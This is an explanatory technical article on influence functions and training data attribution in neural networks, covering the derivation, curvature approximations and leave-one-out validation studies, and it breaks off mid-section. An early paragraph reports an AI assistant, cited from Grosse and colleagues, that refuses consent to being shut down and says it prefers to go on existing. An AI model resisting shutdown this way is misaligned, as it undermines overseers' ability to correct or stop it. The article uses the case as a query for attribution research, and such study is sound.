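# Influence functions in large neural networks: why they are not established practice and what evidence would settle their validity

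## What influence functions compute and what they are meant to predict

An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if one of its training examples had been given slightly less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find the data points that most affected an estimate. Since 2017, machine learning researchers have applied it to neural networks, hoping to identify which training examples caused a model to behave in a particular way.

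*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) discusses an AI assistant that, when a user proposes to shut it down, refuses consent and says it would prefer to go on existing. The reply alone doesn't show whether the model is stitching together passages from its training text or drawing on something more general. A list of the training documents that made the reply more likely would be evidence on this question. Methods that score training examples by their effect on a model's behaviour are called *training data attribution* methods, and influence functions are one family of them. The output or test example under study is called the *query*.

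A model's *parameters* are the numbers learned during training, and a large language model has billions of them. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts a given example. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training set small. The *gradient* of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. The *curvature* of the loss describes how those slopes change as the parameters change.

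### Leaving one example out

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without that example and measuring what changes. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) frame their whole method around how the model's predictions would change if a training point had been absent. That change is the *target quantity*, the real effect that an influence score should estimate. Much of the dispute about influence functions comes from confusing the target quantity with the formula used to estimate it.

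Leave-one-out retraining is infeasible for every example in a large training set. The language model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 365 million passages, about 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Computing a leave-one-out score for each passage would take 365 million more training runs, and even one run at that scale requires a lot of computation.

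Influence functions replace those runs with calculus. After training the model once, we use the slope and curvature of the loss at the final parameters to work out which way those parameters would have shifted if one example had been given less weight.

### Deriving the formula

Write the training examples as $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the parameters as $\theta$, and the loss on an example $z$ as $L(z, \theta)$. Training minimises the average loss

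$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta),$$

and $\theta^\star$ stands for the parameters at the minimum. Now take a little weight away from one example, $z_m$, and let the minimum move:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \big[\, J(\theta) - \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta) \,\big].$$

At $\epsilon = 0$, $\theta(\epsilon)$ is the original model. At $\epsilon = 1/N$, the subtraction cancels the term for $z_m$ and leaves the loss over the other $N-1$ examples. The sum still has $N$ in the denominator, but that does not change where the minimum is. So the path from $\theta(0)$ to $\theta(1/N)$ runs from the original model to the model trained without $z_m$.

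At any minimum the slope is zero in every direction, which gives an equation that holds all along the path:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Let $H = \nabla^2 J(\theta^\star)$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the *Hessian*. If $H$ has an inverse, the implicit function theorem guarantees that near $\epsilon = 0$ the equation picks out one smooth path, and one can find the initial speed along it by differentiating the equation with respect to $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0$ that gives $H\, \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star)$, and hence

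$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

A vector of several billion parameter shifts means little to a user who asked about one output. The chain rule turns it into a single number, the rate at which the loss on a query $q$ changes:

$$I(z_m, q) = \nabla L(q, \theta^\star)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

This is the influence score. Dividing it by $N$ gives the predicted change in the query's loss if $z_m$ were absent.

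From here on, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the query's loss, so the example helped the model toward that output. A negative score means that the example worked against it. Papers use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang measure how the loss changes when an example gains weight, so their formula has a minus sign and a helpful example scores negative. Grosse and colleagues also add weight, but they measure the query's log-probability, which rises when the loss falls, so their positive scores have the same meaning as positive scores here.

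The score is large when the example and the query both push strongly on the same parameters, and changing those parameters would do little to raise the loss on the rest of the data. The inverse Hessian accounts for this second condition. It shrinks the estimated parameter change in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving that way would greatly raise the loss on other examples, and allows a much larger change in shallow directions. Koh and Liang show the difference this makes using logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s. No pixel has a negative value, so any two images overlap positively, and without the Hessian every training 7 is wrongly scored as helpful for recognising a test 7. With the Hessian included, many of the training 7s are correctly scored as harmful for that test image.

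Most of the literature credits Frank Hampel's 1974 work on robust statistics for the influence function, and R. Dennis Cook's papers from 1977 onward for its use in diagnosing regressions. Jaeckel's 1972 "infinitesimal jackknife" is the same first-order idea under another name. The early applications were tiny. Koh and Liang cite a 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg with 24 data points and 10 parameters, small enough to compute everything exactly. Koh and Liang brought the formula to modern machine learning, using approximations of $H^{-1}$ that avoid writing out the matrix.

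### A mean of four numbers

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each data point $x$ is $\tfrac12 (x - \theta)^2$. The $\theta$ that minimizes the total loss is the mean, 4. An influence function estimates how much this $\theta$ would change if the 10 were removed.

The slope of the loss on the 10, at $\theta = 4$, is $4 - 10 = -6$, and the curvature of the average loss is 1. The formula therefore gives a shift of $\tfrac14 \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5$, and a predicted mean of 2.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the predicted shift is in the right direction but a quarter smaller than the actual shift.

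The missing 0.5 arises because the minimum moves faster as the data point is removed. The minimum sits at $\theta(\epsilon) = (4 - 10\epsilon)/(1 - \epsilon)$, which falls at a rate of 6 when $\epsilon = 0$ and almost 11 when $\epsilon = \tfrac14$. The influence function uses the initial rate for the whole step. That rate is based on the curvature of the loss over all four data points, but the curvature decreases as one point is removed, so the minimum shifts more easily.

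Adding a query brings in another straight-line approximation. Take a test value of 2, whose loss at $\theta = 4$ is 2 and whose slope there is also 2. The influence score of the 10 is $2 \times 1 \times (-6) = -12$, which predicts that removing the 10 would change the test loss by $-3$. The sign is right, since the 10 was harmful, but the true change is $-2$. The predicted change would leave a loss of $-1$, which is impossible because half a squared error is never negative. The formula overestimates the change in loss, even though it underestimated the change in the parameter. Scores can be good at sorting examples into helpful and harmful while being some way off on the amounts.

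Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct the first of these errors by dividing each example's predicted shift by $1 - h$, where $h$, the example's *leverage*, measures its share of the curvature. In the mean, each of the four points has a leverage of $\tfrac14$, so the shift of $-1.5$ becomes $-1.5 / 0.75 = -2$, and the prediction changes from 2.5 to 2, which is exact. The correction is a single step of Newton's method on the reduced dataset, which is enough to reach the minimum of a quadratic loss. In logistic regressions on image, email and sound data, they found that the plain formula typically underestimated the effect of removals, while the rescaled one stayed close to the actual effect. The two formulas agreed when there were far more examples than parameters, or under strong regularisation (a penalty on large parameter values).

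The influence function's estimate becomes more accurate as the dataset grows. Removing a number $x$ from a set of $N$ numbers with mean $\theta^\star$ shifts the mean by $(\theta^\star - x)/(N-1)$, while the formula gives $(\theta^\star - x)/N$. The estimate is too small by a fraction $1/N$ of the true shift, which is 25 percent for four numbers, 1 percent for a hundred and 0.01 percent for ten thousand. The error shrinks because removing one example out of many barely changes the curvature, so the linear approximation stays close to the true shift.

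With more than one parameter, the error depends on the number of parameters as well as the size of the dataset. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) worked out the error for logistic regression on idealised random data with $n$ examples and $d$ parameters. Their bounds put the average error from removing one example at about $d^{3/2}/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling the data cuts it to a quarter and doubling the parameters nearly triples it. The proof requires $d$ to be much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, though they do not expect a sudden change in behaviour beyond that. The model that Chang and colleagues trained had about 22 parameters for every passage in its training set, so it is far outside the proven range, and it is not convex either.

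### What the derivation takes for granted

Besides a smooth loss, the argument assumes that there is a single best setting of the parameters, that training has reached it, and that the change to the training set is small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate. Adding or removing one example is a small change to a large training set, but removing a large group may not be. Large neural networks don't meet the first two conditions.

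The uniqueness assumption usually fails for neural networks because they have more parameters than their data can determine. Suppose a model outputs $a + b$ and the target output is 4. Every pair $(a, b)$ that sums to 4 fits equally well, including $(4, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, so the loss is flat along that line and $H$ has no inverse. In such a model, "the parameters without example $z_m$" are not well defined, because retraining can end in different places depending on where it starts.

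The assumption that the model has been trained to the optimum fails because developers stop early, to save money or to prevent overfitting. The derivation requires the gradient of the loss to be zero, but at the stopping point it is not. Further training would therefore move the parameters even if no example were removed. The loss may also curve downward in some directions, which cannot happen at a minimum.

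One can see the damage by splitting the score along the natural axes of the Hessian (its eigenvectors). If $\lambda_k$ is the curvature along axis $k$, and $q_k$ and $m_k$ are the components of the query's and the example's gradients along it, the score is

$$I(z_m, q) = \sum_k \frac{q_k\, m_k}{\lambda_k}.$$

When a direction is almost flat, $\lambda_k$ is close to zero and its term can outweigh all the others. If the curvature is negative, the term has the wrong sign, so an example that helped along that direction is counted as harmful.

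Koh and Liang knew that neural networks violate these conditions but argued that the scores remain informative. Since 2020, researchers have disputed how well the scores match retraining in real networks. In practice, they almost never compute the formula above, so any judgment of accuracy applies to the substitutes they use.

### Making the curvature invertible

The simplest repair is *damping*, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the curvature matrix, so that each $\lambda_k$ in the sum becomes $\lambda_k + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the term for a direction of curvature 10 barely changes, while the term for a direction of curvature 0.0001 is multiplied by about 99 instead of 10,000. Koh and Liang used this value for a small image network that had not converged. However, as Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then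 What is the Question?*, damping amounts to adding a penalty on the distance from the original parameters. The damped formula therefore estimates what would happen if the model had to respond to the removal while staying near those parameters.

Damping also fails if some curvature is more negative than $\lambda$ is positive. Most recent work therefore drops the true Hessian for the *Gauss-Newton Hessian*, $G$. The Hessian is a sum of two parts. One comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, and the other from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. $G$ keeps only the former:

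$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^\top H_i J_i,$$

where $J_i$ holds the slopes of the outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual ones are, $G$ has no negative curvature, and $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse.

The part that $G$ discards is negligible when the network already predicts every training example almost perfectly, or when it is so wide that its outputs respond almost linearly to the parameters (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025, *Better Hessians Matter*). In other cases, $G$ leaves out information about the shape of the loss. Hong and colleagues note that researchers adopted $G$ for training algorithms, where numerical stability matters most, and that this does not show it suits influence functions.

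With both repairs in place, the score becomes

$$I(z_m, q) \approx \nabla L(q, \theta)^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta),$$

now taken at the parameters where training stopped, converged or not. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton matrix as standard practice. Bae and colleagues argue that this version has a target quantity of its own, the proximal Bregman response function, which differs from the result of retraining.

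### Inverting a matrix too large to write down

The curvature matrix has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, it has $10^{18}$ entries and is too large to invert.

The formula requires only the product $v = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla L(q, \theta)$, not the full inverse. We compute $v$ once per query, and each training example then requires only its own gradient and a dot product with $v$. *Iterative solvers* find $v$ by repeatedly multiplying a trial vector by the curvature matrix. Software can do each multiplication without storing the matrix, using about as much computation as a gradient. Koh and Liang tried two of these solvers, *conjugate gradient* and *LiSSA*. Conjugate gradient treats the inversion as a minimisation problem and passes through the whole training set at each step. LiSSA, a method by Agarwal and colleagues, samples a few examples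 at a time and builds up the inverse as a series.

LiSSA is easiest to follow with a single number. To divide 1 by a curvature of 0.5, start from $r = 1$ and keep replacing $r$ with $1 + (1 - 0.5)\,r$. The sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and converges to 2, the correct answer. With a curvature of 0.001, the correct answer is 1,000, and the same recursion needs about 3,000 steps to come within 5 percent of it. Neural networks have many directions of low curvature, so LiSSA often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient. Stopping sooner underestimates the result in those directions. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in their review, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, that sampling also adds noise.

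Conjugate gradient can also fail, because it requires positive curvature in every direction. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, reports that on the raw Hessian the solver repeatedly hit negative curvature and stopped early, and that the scores changed with the iteration limit (10, 40 or 160). Such scores reflect the solver's settings as much as the training data. The study switched to EK-FAC.

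Grosse and colleagues used the *EK-FAC* (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximation to apply influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC replaces $G$ with a matrix whose special form makes it possible to invert with little compute. It does this in three steps, without iterating.

1. Ignore all curvature between layers, so that each layer of the network has its own separate block.
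2. Split each block into two small matrices. The gradient of a layer's weights at one token is a product of two vectors, the layer's inputs $a$ and the error signal $s$ that flows back to its outputs. The exact block averages the combination $aa^\top \otimes ss^\top$ over the data, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The approximation averages $aa^\top$ and $ss^\top$ separately and combines the averages afterwards, which is exact only if inputs and error signals are statistically independent. Up to this point the method is plain K-FAC.
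3. Keep the axes (eigenvectors) of that approximation but throw away its estimates of the curvature along them (the eigenvalues). Measure the curvature along each axis afresh, as the average squared gradient in that direction, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions.

The factored approximation takes far less memory than the exact curvature. A layer with 4096 inputs and 4096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and its exact curvature block has the square of that, about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill more than a petabyte. The two factors are 4096 by 4096 each, and the corrected eigenvalues add a third array of the same size, for a total of around 200 megabytes. That is still three times the memory of the layer's weights, and Grosse and colleagues had to split the blocks further for their largest models. They also computed influence only through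 the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

Hong and colleagues measured how much accuracy these shortcuts lose, using networks small enough for exact curvature, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each eight pixels square. Closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. The largest single loss came from K-FAC's eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. This favors EK-FAC, to the extent that such small networks are a guide. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that for large models EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's, but their proof assumes that the approximation and the true matrix share the same axes and differ only in the curvature along them. EK-FAC never corrects its axes, as Hong and colleagues stress, so the bound omits the error that comes from them.

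### Scores with less curvature, or none

*Gradient similarity* takes less computation because it drops the curvature and scores each example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's, $\nabla L(q, \theta)^\top \nabla L(z_m, \theta)$. When $\lambda$ is much larger than every $\lambda_k$, the damped formula is approximately this score times a constant factor, which does not affect the ranking.

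Gradient similarity can also be justified without the Hessian. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, derives it from a single training step. A step on example $z_m$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla L(z_m, \theta)$, and so changes the query's loss by about $-\eta\, \nabla L(q, \theta)^\top \nabla L(z_m, \theta)$. The TracIn method sums such products over checkpoints saved during training. The sum approximates how much the steps on an example changed the query's loss in total, which is meaningful even if no minimum exists. But it ignores whether other examples would have had the same effect. The raw products also favour examples with large gradients, whatever the query.

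*TrackStar*, the method of Chang and colleagues, sits between gradient similarity and the full formula. It processes every gradient, the query's and the training examples' alike, in the same way:

- divide each component by its typical size during training, which the optimiser has already estimated;
- project the result at random from billions of dimensions down to 65,536;
- apply a curvature correction in the small space, using a matrix that mixes statistics from the training data with statistics from the queries, so that features common to all the queries (the wording of a question template, say) count for less;
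- scale the vector to length one.

The score is the dot product of the two vectors. Because the projected gradients do not depend on the query, one can store them once for the entire training set and search them for every later query. After the scaling, every score lies between $-1$ and $1$, and TrackStar produces only a ranking, since multiplying a score by $1/N$ no longer gives a predicted change in any quantity.

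### What established practice would require

Koh and Liang ended their 2017 paper with the hope that this way of looking at models would become "a standard part of the toolkit". For that to happen, users need to know what a score estimates. For the mean of four numbers, it estimates the effect of leaving an example out. With damping, a substitute Hessian and a half-trained network, that answer is no longer obviously correct, and for a unit-length ranking it is the wrong kind of answer. Bae and colleagues add that without a well-defined quantity to compare against, researchers cannot tell whether a change to the algorithm has improved or worsened its estimates.

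A user also needs to know how large the estimate's error is likely to be. Statisticians can bound this error for convex models with plenty of data, but no comparable bound covers large language models, so the evidence there has to come from experiments. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it was still unclear whether influence functions can reliably identify the training data behind a capability that developers want to remove.

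The computation that influence functions require is justified only if a method that needs less would do worse. For text, the obvious alternative is BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a given fact, but that one further training step on TrackStar's passages raised the model's probability of producing the fact more. The better method therefore depends on the target quantity, and a user who only wants to know where a fact appears in the training data doesn't need a gradient-based method like TrackStar.

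In 2023, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger complained that influence functions had almost no outside validation in neural networks. Roger could point to results on large language models that look reasonable to a reader, and to success at finding mislabelled training examples. Roger later added a correct prediction that language models that learn "A is B" do not thereby learn "B is A". Reasonable-looking results are weak evidence, since a word search can produce them too. Finding mislabelled examples is useful, but it does not show that the scores can predict what a model would do without a given example. Roger wanted researchers to make such predictions and check them by retraining.

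## Retraining without single examples in small networks

Koh and Liang had already done a small check of the kind Roger asked for. They compared the formula's predictions for a test image's loss with the results of leave-one-out retraining, and the two agreed well. Other researchers then applied the method to images, text and medical records. In 2020, three researchers ran the same kind of check on larger networks and found much worse agreement. Much of the doubt about influence functions in deep learning goes back to their paper, although later work has changed what its results seem to mean.

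### A network with 2,616 parameters

Koh and Liang started with a model that satisfies the assumptions, a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters trained on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, found the 500 training images with the largest positive or negative scores, and retrained the model leaving out one of these images each time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely with both conjugate gradient and the faster LiSSA solver.

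Koh and Liang's (2017) evidence for deep learning came from one convolutional network, an image model that slides small filters across a picture. It had 2,616 parameters, and they trained it on a tenth of MNIST because they would have to retrain it many times. After 500,000 training steps it had not converged (another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12), and the Hessian had some negative curvature, so they needed damping. They then left out each of the 100 most influential images in turn and trained for 30,000 more steps from the finished parameters (a *warm start*) instead of retraining from the original initialization (a *cold start*). The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, was 0.86.

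They also argued that incomplete training need not spoil the comparison. Near a minimum, the next step of Newton's method is the sum of two parts. One part continues the unfinished training and is the same whichever example is missing. The other is the response to the missing example, which the influence function tracks. Since the first part adds the same constant to every measured change, it does not change the correlation.

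The correlation of 0.86 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 100 images came from the extremes. Suppose half of them raise the loss when removed and the other half lower it, with effect sizes spread evenly between 1 and 3 units. A method that got every sign right but had no information about the sizes would still score a Pearson correlation of 0.96. Getting the signs right is useful, but the formula is meant to predict the sizes too.

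### Iris, with the exact Hessian

Basu, Pope and Feizi noted in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that this small network was one of the few deep networks on which anyone had shown influence estimates to work. They wanted to know which other networks the estimates would work on.

They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, with four measurements of each flower. Networks for Iris can be small enough to compute and invert the Hessian exactly, so solver error can't explain any failure. They trained each network for 60,000 steps and chose the test flower with the highest loss. They then removed the most influential sixth of the training flowers one at a time, retraining from a warm start for 7,500 steps after each removal. They mostly reported Spearman correlations, which compare the rankings of the predicted and actual changes in loss but not their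 sizes.

For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so damping of 0.001 was added, and the predicted parameter changes were much further from those measured by retraining.

Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, considerably by the time the network had eight. The predicted parameter changes became particularly poor beyond five layers.

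### From MNIST to ImageNet

For larger networks, Basu and colleagues had to use approximate solvers. They chose two test images per network, the one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. For each test image, they removed the 40 top-ranked training images one at a time and retrained for 6 percent of the original number of steps. The table gives the rank correlations and lists the networks roughly from shallow to deep. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

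| Network | MNIST, highest-loss image | MNIST, median-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, median-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
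| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Koh and Liang's result held on the small CNN, which is the network they used, but only when it was trained with weight decay. Without weight decay, the correlation on MNIST fell to 0.35, and no other network exceeded 0.31.

The CIFAR-10 results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. For the highest-loss image, most of the correlations are respectable, and three of the five networks had higher correlations without weight decay. The pattern of correlations falling with depth and improving with weight decay therefore fits Iris and MNIST fairly well, but CIFAR-10 only partly. Basu and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on CIFAR-10 had less spare capacity for their task than those trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a ResNet-18 had a rank correlation of only 0.11 over eight test images, compared with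 0.78 for the small CNN on MNIST.

The last test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, and a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters. Basu and colleagues chose two test photographs at random, one of a kit fox and one of a gila monster. For each, they left out the 50 top-ranked training images one at a time, retraining for two more passes through the data (epochs) each time. Both kinds of correlation were below 0.15 for both photographs.

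Then they checked the ground truth by training the original model for two more epochs without removing any data. The loss on one of the two photographs fell by 0.679, and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The one that fell must have been the fox's, which was 2.634, because the gila monster's was only 0.081 and a loss of this kind can't go below zero. The model was still changing by amounts that could easily exceed the effect of one photograph in 1.2 million.

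By Koh and Liang's argument, drift of this kind would do no harm if it were the same in every retrained model, but Basu and colleagues saw high variability among the retrained models. If that noise had seven times the spread of the real effects, even a perfect predictor of those effects would correlate with the measurements at only about 0.14. The ImageNet result is therefore evidence that nobody can measure the effect of one ImageNet photograph this way, and hardly evidence about influence functions. Basu and colleagues themselves suggest removing groups of images instead. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list this sensitivity to randomness in retraining among the reasons to question using leave-one-out as a target.

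### Why the estimates got worse

Basu and colleagues attributed the poor estimates partly to high curvature of the loss. On Iris, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew as they added layers, while the correlation between influence estimates and retraining results fell. When they raised the weight decay of a deep network from 0.03 to 0.075, the curvature dropped and the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.72.

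The link is suggestive, but high curvature alone does not make a first-order estimate wrong. As with the mean of four numbers, the error depends on how much the curvature *changes* between the original model and the retrained one, and the largest eigenvalue is only an indirect measure of that change. Stronger weight decay also shrinks the parameters, removes flat directions and leaves fewer places for training to end up, and the experiment cannot show which of these effects helped.

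Solver error looks like a smaller problem, at least on Iris, where LiSSA's estimates had only slightly lower correlations than the exact ones. But the gap widened with depth, and the large networks had no exact estimates for comparison.

The rank correlation varied widely with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small CNN with weight decay. This is a problem for users, who usually have one particular output to explain and no way of knowing where in that range its correlation falls.

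*Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) explains why weak regularisation should make influence estimates less accurate in very wide networks with one hidden layer. The true effect of removing an example depends on the error that a model trained without the example would make on it, but the formula uses the error of the model trained with it. A wide network with little regularisation fits its training examples almost perfectly, so this second error is close to zero, and the formula predicts almost no effect even for an example that the model would get wrong if it had not been trained on it. In the mean of four numbers, each point had a leverage of a quarter and the formula fell short by a quarter, whereas here the leverage approaches 1.

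Apart from a small second-order term, they proved that the relative error is at least

$$\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\min} + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularisation (a penalty on moving away from the initial parameters) and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how similarly the network treats each pair of training examples. If the two are equal, the formula misses at least half of the effect. If $\lambda$ is a tenth of $\lambda_{\min}$, it misses at least 91 percent. Missing the same share for every example would leave the ranking alone, but leverage varies. A second bound indicates that the formula does best on examples with many others like them and worst on rare ones.

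Zhang and Zhang also estimated the effect of removing an example without a first-order approximation. They used the fact that a sufficiently wide network behaves like kernel regression, a simpler model for which one can calculate this effect directly. They compared the calculated effects with those of real retraining for the 40 most influential images. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes (cars and planes), the rank correlation was 0.86 for networks with 10,000 hidden units and 0.96 for networks with 80,000.

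So width does not make the effect of one example unpredictable, and the first-order formula may be causing the trouble on Iris. However, these networks differ greatly from a ResNet. They had one trained layer and 5,000 training images, and each training step used all the data, so the order of the examples added no randomness.

### How much the tests can show

Basu and colleagues presented their paper at the ICLR conference in May 2021, and later papers have continued to cite its conclusion. In 2023, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues treated it as established that existing methods predict the result of leave-one-out retraining poorly. *IMU* (2025), which proposes a method for making models forget training data, cites the paper for the view that influence estimates are often "brittle and unreliable", while noting that others have defended them. Because later work relies on these experiments,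 their design deserves some scrutiny.

Each number in the table comes from one test image and 40 removals. With 40 pairs, a rank correlation below about 0.31 is not distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 percent level, so the order of the bottom few networks on MNIST is not meaningful. The fall from 0.87 for the small CNN to 0.22 for ResNet-50 is far too big to be due to chance with 40 pairs, but it could partly depend on the choice of test image.

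Retraining only without the top-ranked examples probably made the method look more accurate than it is. When Basu and colleagues used training images from the 30th percentile of the scores instead, the small CNN's correlations dropped sharply. This drop may matter little in practice, since few users care about the exact order of examples that have little effect. A worse problem is that testing only the top-ranked examples cannot reveal an example with a large real effect and a score near zero, because nobody retrains without it.

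Removing examples at random would catch such cases. Bae and colleagues did this on MNIST with 20 removals per network, and found rank correlations with cold-start retraining between −0.08 and 0.12 for five networks, including LeNet and VGG13. Most randomly chosen examples have tiny effects, though, so this test needs many repeated runs. A more recent experiment, in *LoRIF* (2026), used a small language model, GPT-2 small, with 1,024 training sequences, 50 randomly chosen removals and 487 queries. Repeating everything with 50 random seeds took 2,550 training runs in total. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that the leave-one-out correlation of another attribution method was close to zero for single runs but approached 0.9 after averaging over hundreds of seeds.

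Short warm-start retraining helps the formula, which describes small movements away from the trained parameters and does not account for the possibility that a fresh run might end up somewhere else. Basu and colleagues found that warm and cold starts gave similar parameters and correlations. Bae and colleagues did not find this on MNIST. For AlexNet, another image network, the formula's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.58 with warm-start retraining and −0.08 with cold-start retraining.

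But stopping early can also make a correct prediction look wrong. In 7,500 steps of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, the parameters easily reach their new minimum in a direction with curvature 1, but cover only about 7 percent of the distance in a direction with curvature 0.001. The undamped formula predicts the full distance in both, and it predicts the largest shifts in the flat directions, where retraining has made the least progress. This could explain some of the gap between 0.97 and 0.508 on Iris, since weight decay adds curvature to every flat direction, but the published results don't show how much.

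### Epifano and colleagues' reply

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated each of the Iris experiments 50 times with different random initialisations. They found that regularisation still helped, but that width and depth had no statistically significant effect on the rank correlation. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

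This is a fair objection to the Iris curves, but the new experiment differed from the original in two ways. Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers frozen, fitting the last one is essentially logistic regression, where everyone agrees that influence functions work, so the test had little chance of detecting harm from depth. They also removed the 40 training flowers with the highest loss, whereas Basu and colleagues had removed those with the highest influence.

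Their evidence on curvature is hard to use because the text and a figure caption are inconsistent. According to the text, the largest eigenvalue rose significantly with width and depth, as in the earlier paper, but the caption reports no difference.

Their results for larger models agreed with the paper they were criticising. They tested a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten times each, and only the small network on MNIST had a significant correlation. The accuracy of the influence estimates fell steeply as the number of parameters grew. Random initialization is unlikely to explain the whole pattern either, because Basu and colleagues varied it for the small CNN and LeNet on MNIST and saw little change in the correlations.

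Epifano and colleagues also criticized the measurements themselves on two grounds. The first was that rank correlation can mislead. They show two plots that both have a rank correlation of about 0.85. In one, the estimates follow the true changes closely, apart from scale, and in the other they are far off. This is a good reason to distrust high rank correlations, but it doesn't explain the low ones that gave influence functions their bad reputation.

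The other complaint concerned retraining. Epifano and colleagues plotted the test loss during warm-start retraining. On Iris it settled smoothly, but on MNIST it jumped about, which suggests that the network had left the minimum it started from. If so, the measured change partly reflects a move to a different solution, which the formula was not designed to predict. They conclude that the tests are too flawed to show that influence functions are inaccurate, but admit that they could not establish where or why the procedure breaks down. The same flaws prevent the tests from showing that influence functions are accurate.

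### Sensitivity to the test image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou's earlier paper, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), has a similar title but concerns a different problem. They altered the test images and left the model and its training data unchanged. They took a large image network, trained only its last layer to tell roses from sunflowers using 1,000 photographs, and computed influence scores for 200 test photographs. Then they changed each test photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, to lower the scores of its three most influential training images.

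The predicted label stayed the same, but on average only two of the top five training images remained in the top five, and the scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. In one case the order almost completely reversed. Random noise of about the same strength still left a rank correlation of 0.8.

This matters to anyone who shows influence scores to users as explanations, since an attacker could change the explanation without changing the prediction. It is not evidence that the scores are wrong, because Ghorbani and colleagues never retrained without the listed images. They point out that an interpretation method can work correctly on both inputs while the network itself responds very differently to them. Even perfect leave-one-out retraining could produce different lists for the two versions of a photograph.

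## What the scores estimate when the assumptions fail

Basu and colleagues compared influence scores with retraining because the formula approximates retraining when its assumptions hold. Bae and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison for neural networks. They say that after the usual adjustments (damping, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, parameters from an unfinished training run), the formula accurately estimates a different quantity. To support this, they split the mismatch between the scores and retraining into five parts and measured each one.

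### Five differences between retraining and the scores

The five parts come from starting with cold-start retraining and changing one thing at a time until only the computed score is left.

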